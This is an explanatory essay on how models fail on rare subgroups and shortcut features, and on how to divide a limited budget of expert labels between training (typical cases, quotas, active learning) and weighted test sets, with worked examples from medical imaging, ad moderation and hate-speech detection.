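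A model could instead learn a rule covering all 1,000 kinds from just 30 of them and apply it to the other 970. Noise would also matter less, because all 300 labels are evidence about the same rule. Feldman's argument that a model has to memorise rare cases doesn't apply here, since it concerns labels that the model can't work out from other kinds.

The model may learn a shortcut instead. Suppose a shortcut gives the right answer for all of the 30 most common kinds but for only 60 per cent of the others. If the training labels cover only those 30 kinds, none of them will contradict the shortcut. A model that learns it will be right on 81 per cent of cases in the usual mix and 61 per cent in an equal mix. With one label on each of the 300 most common kinds, about 108 labels would contradict the shortcut. The model might then drop it, or keep it and memorise the exceptions.

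### Birds on the wrong background

Neural networks often keep the shortcut. For *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training set of 4,795 images, 95 per cent of waterbirds had water behind them and 95 per cent of landbirds had land. Only 56 images showed a waterbird on land. A standard network learned to classify every training image correctly, including those 56. On new images it was right 97.3 per cent of the time on average, but only 60.0 per cent on the worst of the four combinations of bird type and background.

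Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) report the accuracy for each group in *Just Train Twice*. Their network did better on the worst group because they chose its training settings for that purpose.

| Group | Approximate share of training images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73% | 99.3% |
| Waterbird on water | 22% | 96.3% |
| Landbird on water | 4% | 73.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 1% | 72.6% |

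The average weighted by these shares is again 97.3 per cent. If the four groups were equally common, the same network would score about 85 per cent.

### Why the network memorises the exceptions

A network that can fit every image could have learned to recognise birds and memorised the few images it still got wrong. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) proposes that, among models that fit the training data, training favours the one that has to memorise the fewest examples.

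They tested this on artificial data with 3,000 training examples. Each example had two sets of features, one reflecting the true label and one reflecting a shortcut. The shortcut matched the label in 2,700 examples and contradicted it in 300. The features reflecting the true label were much noisier than the shortcut features. Given the experiment's settings, even the best use of those noisier features would get about 16 per cent of examples wrong.

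| What the model relies on | Examples left to memorise | If half of the examples were exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| The shortcut | about 300 | about 1,500 |
| The true features | about 480 | about 480 |

With 300 exceptions, the shortcut requires less memorising. Large models got about 55 per cent of new cases in the worst group wrong, compared with 28.5 per cent for the best small model, which had too little capacity to memorise the exceptions. When half the examples were exceptions, large models did better on the worst group than any small model.

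The training gave each group equal total weight, so a rare example counted more than a common one. This didn't help the large models, because once a model fits every training example, there is no error left to weight.

Discarding common examples worked much better. The task was to tell whether the celebrity in a photograph had blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 photographs showed blond men. Large networks trained on all the photographs, with or without the weights, misclassified more than half of new photographs of blond men. Sagawa and colleagues then cut every group down to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4 per cent of the data. A large network trained on this smaller set had an error of 15.1 per cent on the worst group. Its average error was 11.1 per cent, compared with 4.6 per cent for the best network trained on all the photographs without the weights.

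Removing common examples helped, which is good evidence that they can do harm. It is weaker evidence for why they do. The supporting theorem concerns linear models in which exceptions make up at most 1 example in 2,001. The paper also acknowledges that a network might learn a shortcut instead of the true rule for other reasons, such as the true rule being more complicated.

*Just Train Twice* keeps all the data. It trains a first model briefly, finds the training examples that model gets wrong, and trains a second model that sees those examples many more times. On the birds, this raised accuracy on the worst group from 72.6 to 86.7 per cent, while average accuracy fell from 97.3 to 93.3 per cent. The developer still needs some labelled exceptions to choose the training settings. When Liu and colleagues chose them by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, accuracy on the worst group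 was only 62.5 per cent.

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves for a simple class of models that relying on a shortcut can improve performance on data like the training data, which is the usual measure of success. But a judge that rewarded length could memorise the ratings of the few long, weak critiques in its training set and still overrate a new one.

### The chest drain

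In the bird experiment, the researchers knew the groups because they had created them. In practice, a label such as "collapsed lung" may cover several kinds of case that nobody has recorded separately. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call this hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*.

They examined an existing model for detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, the tube that doctors commonly insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then marked which of the test patients with collapsed lungs had a drain, and 80 per cent did. The team measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it. An AUC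 of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Collapsed lungs in the test | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

The model was worst at detecting untreated collapsed lungs, which are the most important to find because they can be fatal. Its overall score depended mostly on patients whose condition a doctor had already recognised and begun treating with a drain.

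Rarity was only one of the causes the team found. A hip fracture model detected 98.1 per cent of all fractures but 90.0 per cent of the subtle ones, which made up 6 per cent of the total. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, however, a model did better on the rarer finding. Its AUC was 0.98 for scans with metal implants, which made up only 11 per cent of abnormal scans, and 0.76 for scans with joint wear, which made up 43 per cent. Joint wear is hard to see, and the original labels had marked only 60 per cent of the scans with it as abnormal. More labels of the same quality would probably not have helped much.

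Finding such subgroups takes either luck or an expert's time. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried grouping scans automatically by how the model represented them internally. This worked for collapsed lungs, where 84 per cent of scans in a group with few errors had drains, compared with 17 per cent in a group with many errors. The method didn't separate the implants or the joint wear. According to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), the relevant subgroups in medical imaging still often don't match the patient information that developers have.

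### Recent results on rare diseases

Newer models still usually do worse on rare diseases. In *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), a competition for chest X-ray models, performance fell steadily from diseases present in more than 10 per cent of cases to those present in fewer than 0.1 per cent. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) reports a steeper fall for language models that diagnose rare diseases. Eight small open models ranked the right disease first in about 40 per cent of cases for the less rare diseases, but none did so in more than 5 per cent for the rarest. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, reached 18.6 per cent on the rarest diseases, and 22.4 per cent with reasoning. Some of the drop comes from counting every case equally. When each disease counts equally instead, accuracy falls less, by a factor of about two to six.

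Special training methods for rare categories don't fully solve the problem. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026) compared several on chest X-rays and found that the choice of method didn't fully determine which rare findings a model missed.

Models sometimes do better on rare cases than on common ones. *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* found that nine of ten models scored higher on rare diseases than on common ones in a collection of teaching cases. Rare diseases made up 46 per cent of that collection, compared with 9 per cent of a set of real clinical cases. Teachers may choose rare diseases that look distinctive, which would make them easier to diagnose. In *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups*, a model for predicting long-term opioid use after surgery did better for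 Black patients, who made up less than 5 per cent of the sample, than for White patients. The gap shrank when the researchers compared patients with similar characteristics. The size of a subgroup alone doesn't determine how accurate a model is on it, so developers have to measure that accuracy.

The change from a skewed mix to a more equal one also happens in practice. Doctors want models to identify where a cancer began when it has spread from an unknown origin. According to *Integrating artificial intelligence into cancers of unknown primary diagnosis and treatment*, developers train these models mostly on common cancers, but rare types make up a far higher proportion of cases among the patients who need them.

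### Common and uncommon wording

Pretraining data also has a long tail of rare cases. In *Lexical Popularity*, Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026) tested four open language models with public pretraining data and 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each test question, they counted how often its seven-token sequences occurred in that data. Models were generally more accurate on questions with common sequences. The largest difference, up to 20 per cent, was on PIQA, a test of practical knowledge about physical objects.

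Questions with common wording may simply be easier. To check this, the team replaced nouns and verbs with synonyms, most of them rarer. These are the results for OLMo 7B on three tests with two options per question, so guessing gives 50 per cent:

| Test | Original | With synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge (PIQA) | 79.2% | 64.6% |
| Cause and effect (COPA) | 85.0% | 65.0% |
| Grammatical agreement | 94.7% | 83.1% |

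Replacing words with synonyms removed at least half of the model's advantage over guessing on the first two tests and about a quarter on the third. Some of the drop may come from bad substitutions, because words that a dictionary lists as synonyms can't always replace each other. A language model classified about 95 per cent of a sample of the new sentences as keeping their meaning. If that is right, altered meanings can't explain most of a drop of 15 or 20 points, though some of the new sentences may still be awkward.

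The models didn't seem to have memorised the questions. When Ruzzetti and colleagues gave them the first half of each question, their accuracy in reproducing the rest didn't predict which questions they got right. A model can therefore depend on familiar wording without having stored the test. Larger current models may do this less, but a judge built on a small model could still have trouble with an ordinary objection phrased unusually, even if its experts had rated many objections of that kind.

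### The case for starting with typical examples

However, when there are very few labels, it is usually a mistake for experts to label unusual cases first. Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022) argue in *Active Learning on a Budget* that typical examples are better at first and unusual ones only later.

Their theory divides cases into an easy region and a hard one, and assumes that the model learns each separately. If *p* is the share of easy cases, and the team labels *m*₁ easy cases and *m*₂ hard ones, the average error is

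$$\text{error}=p\,E(m_1)+(1-p)\,E(\alpha m_2)$$

*E* is a function that falls as the number of labels grows, and α is how much a hard label teaches compared with an easy one. In their example, *p* is 0.8, α is 0.1 and the error falls exponentially. If *E*(*m*) = e^(−*m*/100), and the existing labels are a random sample, one more label reduces the average error by these amounts:

| Labels so far | One more easy label | One more hard label |
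|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.36 points | 0.02 points |
| 473 | 0.018 points | 0.018 points |
| 1,000 | 0.0003 points | 0.016 points |

At first, labels for easy cases help far more than labels for hard ones, because the model learns from them quickly and they apply to most cases. Once the model gets nearly all the easy cases right, another easy label adds almost nothing. In this example, hard cases become the better choice after 473 labels, but that would happen after 47 if the error fell ten times as fast.

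The experiments used image collections, mostly with one to ten labels per class in each round. The team's method grouped similar unlabelled images into clusters and chose the most typical image from each of the largest clusters. With ten labels chosen this way, a model that also learned from unlabelled images reached 93.2 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, 39.4 points more than with ten random labels. Methods that chose the images a model was least certain about did no better than random selection.

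Choosing difficult images might have given poor results only because a model with ten labels can't tell which images are difficult. To rule this out, Hacohen and colleagues measured difficulty with a network trained on all the labels, and choosing the hardest images still gave poor results. With many labels the order reversed, and choosing typical images did worse than other methods.

### How both results can be right

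The two lines of research measure different things. Hacohen and colleagues minimise the average error, while the bird experiments are about the worst group. In the two-region example, a team with 100 labels could divide them in these ways:

| Labels | Average error | Error on hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| All on easy cases | 49% | 100% |
| Random | 56% | 98% |
| All on hard cases | 98% | 90% |

Even 100 labels on hard cases barely reduce the error on them, so it is reasonable to label only easy cases as long as the system can recognise hard cases and pass them to a person. But with 1,000 labels, splitting them evenly between easy and hard cases instead of choosing cases at random reduces the average error from 16 to 13 per cent and the error on hard cases from 82 to 61 per cent.

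"Typical" also doesn't mean "frequent". The clustering method takes one image from each cluster, which is much closer to labelling one example of each of the 300 most common kinds than ten examples of each of 30. When the team took the most typical images without clustering, it got many near copies and much worse results. So the experiments support labelling common kinds early, but not labelling them repeatedly.

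The theory also leaves out shortcuts. It assumes that the model learns the two regions separately, so in the theory an extra easy label can never harm the hard region. The results from discarding common photographs suggest that it can when a network shares features between common and rare cases. A team that suspects a shortcut therefore has reason to label some exceptions earlier than the theory recommends.

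It is hard to know in advance whether a labelling budget is small. Hacohen and Weinshall (2023) stress in *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* that the same number of labels may be small for one problem and large for another. Pretraining probably makes a given budget effectively larger, because the model can handle many ordinary cases before it sees any expert labels. For example, the conceptual-reasoning judge at first overrated fluent but weak critiques, so more ratings of obviously good critiques would probably have taught it little.

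## How should a fixed number of expert labels be spent?

Labelling typical cases early and exceptions later is sensible, but the team still has to decide which unlabelled cases to send to the experts next. In active learning, it uses a model or a rule to choose them. The team trains a model on the labels it has, selects a batch of new cases, has the experts label them, retrains, and repeats until the label budget runs out. Some of that budget must also go to a test set, and the cases most useful for training rarely give a fair measure of the model's performance.

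### Five ways to choose

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 unlabelled scans and a model trained on a small first batch.

- Random selection gives every scan the same chance. It assumes nothing about the model, but a kind of scan that makes up 1 per cent of the pool will get only about 3 of 300 labels.
- Uncertainty sampling takes the model's probability of disease for each scan and picks the scans closest to 0.5. It assumes that the model is unsure where it is wrong.
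- Core-Set spreads the labels out. It compares the model's internal representations of the scans, picks the scan farthest from its nearest labelled neighbour, and repeats. It assumes that distance in the representation reflects differences that matter for the diagnosis, and it can waste labels on oddities such as a corrupted file.
- Balancing by category sets a quota for each kind of scan. It assumes that someone can tell the category before an expert has seen the scan, and that the model's errors differ between these categories.
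- Pairing looks for two scans that the model represents as nearly alike but labels differently, and an expert then labels both. It assumes that neighbours in the representation really are alike. It can't find a group of scans that the model gets wrong in the same way every time.

### Google's confusable advertisements

Google used pairing to fine-tune models that recognise unsafe advertisements, such as clickbait. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe the procedure:

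1. A language model labels a large set of ads as clickbait or benign, using only a description in its prompt.
2. A program groups the ads labelled clickbait into clusters of similar ads, and does the same for the benign ones.
3. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, the program finds pairs of ads that are close together but have different labels. If there are too many pairs for the budget, it prefers those that cover more of the collection.
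4. Experts label these ads. A random part of the labels goes to fine-tuning and the rest to testing, and the cycle starts again with the fine-tuned model.

The team stopped after five or six rounds, when the models were no longer improving. By then it had used about 250 training examples on the harder of two tasks and 400 to 450 on the easier one, plus 150 to 250 for testing. For comparison, it trained the same models on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers. The table gives each model's agreement with the experts in Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance.

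| Model | Task | Crowd labels | Selected expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters | Easier | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 1.8 billion parameters | Harder | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 3.25 billion parameters | Easier | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 3.25 billion parameters | Harder | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The larger model improved a lot. The smaller one did not, but it needed only a few hundred expert labels to match the results from 100,000 crowd labels. Neither model came close to the experts' agreement with each other, which was 0.81 and 0.78.

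It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from pairing. Agreement between the crowd workers and the experts was only 0.59 and 0.41, and about 95 per cent of the crowd labels were benign, whereas about 40 per cent of the selected ads were positive. There is no comparison with a model trained on a few hundred randomly chosen expert labels, which would isolate the effect of pairing.

The test has a more serious problem, because its ads came from the same selection procedure. Less than 1 per cent of real traffic is clickbait. A model that catches 70 per cent of clickbait and wrongly flags 15 per cent of benign ads would have a kappa of 0.56 on a test with 40 per cent clickbait. At 1 per cent clickbait, the same error rates would give a kappa of about 0.07, and fewer than 1 in 20 flagged ads would be clickbait. The model would probably make fewer mistakes on ordinary ads than on confusable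 ones, so its performance on real traffic could be much better, but this test can't measure that. If the random division separated the two ads of a pair, some test ads also had a near copy in the training set.

The study is good evidence that a few hundred careful labels can teach a model to handle borderline ads better, but it doesn't show how well the model would screen Google's traffic.

### When a model is wrong and sure of it

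Uncertainty sampling can fail when the first labels leave out some kinds of case. Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, trained a classifier to find hate speech against religious groups, which made up 1.34 per cent of a collection of social media comments. When a target is this rare, people usually find their first examples by keyword search, which favours some kinds over others. To imitate this, Silcock and Löwe started with 50 hateful comments that were all about Muslims and 50 comments outside the target class. Each selection rule then chose 1,000 more comments over ten rounds. The table shows the share of hateful test comments that the final classifier found, averaged over 25 runs.

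| Selection rule | Hate against Muslims | Hate against other religious groups |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling | 10% | 2% |
| Core-Set | 30% | 16% |
| Random | 49% | 17% |
| Discriminative active learning | 53% | 55% |

Silcock and Löwe attribute the 2 per cent to the classifier's misplaced confidence. A classifier trained only on anti-Muslim hate gives an antisemitic comment a low probability of being hateful, well away from 0.5, so uncertainty sampling rarely picks it. Discriminative active learning ignores those probabilities and instead trains a second model to tell labelled comments from unlabelled ones, then picks the comments most clearly unlike the labelled set. Of the 101 hateful comments it found for labelling, 94 were about the missing groups.

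That explanation is probably incomplete. Uncertainty sampling found 69 hateful comments, about 27 of them from the missing groups, while 1,000 random comments would contain only about eight. It therefore collected more of the missing kinds than random sampling, but its classifier recognised fewer of them. The classifier also missed most anti-Muslim comments, so the borderline comments in its training set may have made it less likely to flag any comment.

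None of the rules worked well overall, since at least four in five flagged comments were false alarms. Uncertainty sampling was among the best rules on a collection of news articles, where the target was easier to recognise. It found 90 per cent of the articles on the missing topic, compared with 56 per cent for random sampling. The danger is therefore greatest when the target is rare and hard to define, as it is in many expert judgements.

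### Choosing a hospital before choosing a scan

A shortcut causes the same kind of misplaced confidence. A network that judges birds by their background will be sure that a waterbird on land is a landbird, so uncertainty sampling will often pass over the images that could correct it. Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning of Robust Models*, propose averaging the uncertainty over everything from one source, such as a hospital or a camera:

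$$\text{score}(s)=\frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{i\in s}H_i$$

Here *H* is the model's uncertainty about case *i*, and *n*ₛ is the number of unlabelled cases from source *s*. Suppose the uncertainties are 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 for four scans from hospital A, and 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 for four from hospital B. Ordinary uncertainty sampling starts with A's first scan because it has the highest uncertainty. The new rule compares the hospitals' averages, 0.3 for A and 0.5 for B, so it selects scans from B to label next. The model may also be wrong about B's fourth scan, despite its low uncertainty.

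The researchers tested this on images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals and drew each hospital's share of the pool at random. The table shows how many labels each rule needed to reach a given accuracy at the hospital where the model was least accurate.

| Selection rule | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain hospital | 21 | 27 | 66 |
| Equal numbers from each hospital | 5 | 34 | 464 |
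| Most uncertain images | 48 | 102 | 370 |
| Random | 35 | Not reached | Not reached |

Equal quotas were fine for modest accuracy, but they needed seven times as many labels as the new rule to reach 90 per cent. The new rule's advantage shrank in other experiments when each source contained a mixture of subgroups, or when the true features were easier to learn than the shortcut. A hospital whose scans are merely blurred could also mislead the rule, since blur makes a model uncertain too.

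### Quotas for 108 body structures

Balancing by category sounds simple until someone has to decide what counts as a category. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is More in the Long Tail*, trained a model to outline 108 anatomical structures in three-dimensional scans. Their method favours small structures, structures on which the model does badly, and structures with few labels so far. For the last of these, a structure with *n* labels gets the score

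$$D=\frac{1}{1+\log(1+n)}$$

The score falls from 1 with no labels to 0.29 with ten, but only to 0.18 with a hundred. Each rib and vertebra counted as a separate structure, so each looked neglected even when the team had labelled many others like it. In early trials, ribs and vertebrae took over 80 per cent of the budget. The team then limited ribs and vertebrae to 15 per cent of a batch each.

With 40 per cent of the training labels, the method reached 98.3 per cent of the performance of a model trained on all of them. On the 18 hardest structures it did slightly better than that model, scoring 0.622 compared with 0.610 for overlap with the experts' outlines, where 1 is a perfect match. Most of this advantage seems to come from a better balance of common and rare structures, because a model trained on all the data but shown rare structures more often scored 0.618.

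A small project couldn't copy the method directly, because the 40 per cent was about 28,000 labels, not counting another 15,000 that the team used to find out which structures the model did badly on. But the problem with the ribs could easily recur on a small scale. If a team collecting critiques gave every book its own quota, ten similar books on one topic could take most of the labels.

### When the choice made no difference

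Ye and Benton compared three ways of choosing which of a writer model's outputs an expert should comment on. The first chose outputs at random. The second chose those whose scores varied most when the reward model graded them repeatedly. The third chose those on which the reward model and the expert disagreed most about how an output compared with others for the same prompt. No method was better than the others at making the reward model agree with the expert, and two prompts written from the same comments differed more than the methods did on average.

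This null result covers a narrow case. The rules chose from only about 100 outputs, and the comments went into the reward model's prompt rather than into fine-tuning. Choosing by disagreement also couldn't have saved expert time, since the expert had to grade the whole pool first.

Other experiments with pretrained models support the same conclusion, however. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on choices between pairs of answers. Choosing the pairs by uncertainty gave little or no improvement over random selection and took about 20 times as long per round. It helped mainly with one small model that sometimes lost much of its general ability during training. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, uncertainty sampling was the rule that most often did slightly better than random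 selection, but no rule did so reliably.

Oh and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model needs so little guidance that almost any varied sample is enough. This fits the results if the random sample already contains the cases the model needs. It doesn't cover kinds of case that are too rare to appear in the sample, or cases where a shortcut gives the wrong answer. For a few hundred labels, random selection with quotas for known rare kinds therefore seems a better default than uncertainty sampling.

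### Retraining only the last layer

A small number of well-chosen labels can sometimes repair a model that relies on a shortcut. A network's earlier layers find features, and its last layer combines them into an answer. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) kept the earlier layers and trained a new last layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group.

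| Task | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on land and water | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Blond hair | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |

The new layer could use only features that the network already computed, so the network must have learned to recognise birds as well as backgrounds. Another experiment supports this: a network whose training data contained no exceptions got only 38.4 per cent of the worst group right on ordinary images, but 94 per cent when a plain grey background replaced the scenery.

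The repair failed when the shortcut matched the label perfectly in training and was much simpler than the true features, for example when an easily read digit appeared above every photograph of a car or truck. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tried the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it could improve performance on the worst group but left the model susceptible to shortcuts.

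*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) found that retraining the last layer works mainly because the set used for it is balanced, although some researchers had reported that balance wasn't needed. When that set was as lopsided as the original training data, retraining did no better than ordinary training. A team that suspects its judge of rewarding length should therefore use its labels to find long weak critiques and short strong ones, since more critiques in the usual mix would probably not help.

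### Training or testing?

Every label used for training makes the test less precise. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) measured this trade-off for models that answer questions about medical images. A hospital could accept a model's answer without review if a confidence score was above a threshold. It could use labels to train a better confidence score, or to set a threshold that guarantees, with 95 per cent confidence, that at most 20 per cent of the accepted answers are wrong. The researchers counted how many answers the hospital could then accept.

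| Labels | Models | All labels on the threshold | Half on training, half on the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Five together | 6.8% | 37.6% |
| 500 | One strong model | 48.7% | 5.1% |

Using half the labels to train a confidence score was worthwhile when the existing score was poor, but when it was already good, training used up labels needed for the guarantee. The experiment did not train the model itself, but the same reasoning applies to a judge that can already rate arguments well without seeing any expert labels.

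### Why the test needs two kinds of sample

A random test set contains few rare cases, so some test labels should go to rare groups the team already knows about. The rest should go to random cases, which can reveal problems nobody thought to look for.

Simply pooling the two samples would give the rare groups too much influence. The solution is to weight each test case by one over its probability of selection:

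$$\text{estimated accuracy}=\frac1N\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{test}}\frac{c_i}{\pi_i}$$

*N* is the number of cases in the pool, *c* is 1 if the model got case *i* right and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that the case entered the test. A case with a 1 in 50 chance of entering gets a weight of 50 because it stands for 50 cases. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash reports, used such weights after deliberately choosing many reports that its model was unsure about.

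The method requires every case to have a known, nonzero chance of selection. Google's pairing fails this condition because benign ads that resembled no clickbait could not enter the test, so no weights could turn its result into an estimate for ordinary traffic. Very small probabilities are also risky, because one wrong label on a case that stands for a thousand others can distort the total.

Deliberately choosing which cases experts label can also make a test more efficient. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) reports needing 15 to 28 per cent fewer expert labels than uniform sampling. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes a simulation for a text classifier with a rare target. Sampling equally from ten bands of predicted probability made the estimated share of targets found almost three times less variable.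 In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, Ma and Candès (2026) combine this kind of selection with the model's predictions for the unlabelled cases, which they correct using the labelled ones. When they compared rates of enlarged hearts in older and younger patients, each label was as informative as nearly three randomly chosen ones.

### Dividing 500 labels

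Suppose the hospital can afford 500 labels for its 10,000 scans, of which 400 come from a mobile clinic with an older scanner. One reasonable division is:

| Use | Labels | How the team chooses the scans |
|---|---|---|
| Overall test | 150 | At random from all 10,000 |
| Extra test of the mobile clinic | 50 | At random from its remaining scans |
| Second opinions | 50 | At random from the test scans |
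| First round of training | 100 | One typical scan from each of 100 clusters |
| Later training | 150 | Random, with quotas for the mobile clinic and suspected exceptions |

The team should draw the test scans first and keep all other scans of those patients out of training. If it chose the hardest scans for training first, a random test set drawn from the rest would be too easy. A random sample of 150 scans has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one scan of any given type that makes up 2 per cent of the pool. The second opinions show how noisy the labels are.

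Suppose the 150 random scans include 6 from the mobile clinic, which makes 56 with the extra ones, and the model gets these results:

| Source | Scans in pool | Tested | Correct | Accuracy | Scans each test case stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main hospital | 9,600 | 144 | 126 | 87.5% | 66.7 |
| Mobile clinic | 400 | 56 | 35 | 62.5% | 7.1 |

The unweighted accuracy is 161 out of 200, or 80.5 per cent. After weighting, 126 of the correct answers represent 8,400 scans and the other 35 represent 250, so the estimated accuracy is 8,650 out of 10,000, or 86.5 per cent.

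The extra sample makes the estimate of overall accuracy only slightly less precise. The uncertainty is 5.2 points either way, compared with about 4.7 if all 200 test scans had been chosen at random. But a fully random sample would have included only about eight scans from the mobile clinic, and the uncertainty in the model's accuracy there would have been about 34 points. With 56 clinic scans, it is about 13 points, which is small enough to show that the model does much worse there.

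How many of the 200 test scans should come from the mobile clinic depends on what the hospital needs to know. The most precise overall estimate would use only about 11, but if both sources should count equally, the number should be closer to 100. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (Singh, 2026) shows that equal division is the better default in the second case. It also shows that, when results vary equally within both groups, equal division is 1/(4π(1 − π)) times as efficient as proportional division, where π is the rare group's share. At 4 per cent, the factor is about 6.5.

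The team can change the split between training and test labels as the work goes on. After the first 100 training labels, it can use cross-validation to compare models trained on 50 and on 90 of them. If the error is still falling quickly, the remaining 150 training labels are probably worth buying. If the error has hardly changed, the team could move some of those 150 to the test set. The team shouldn't look at the test results to make this decision.
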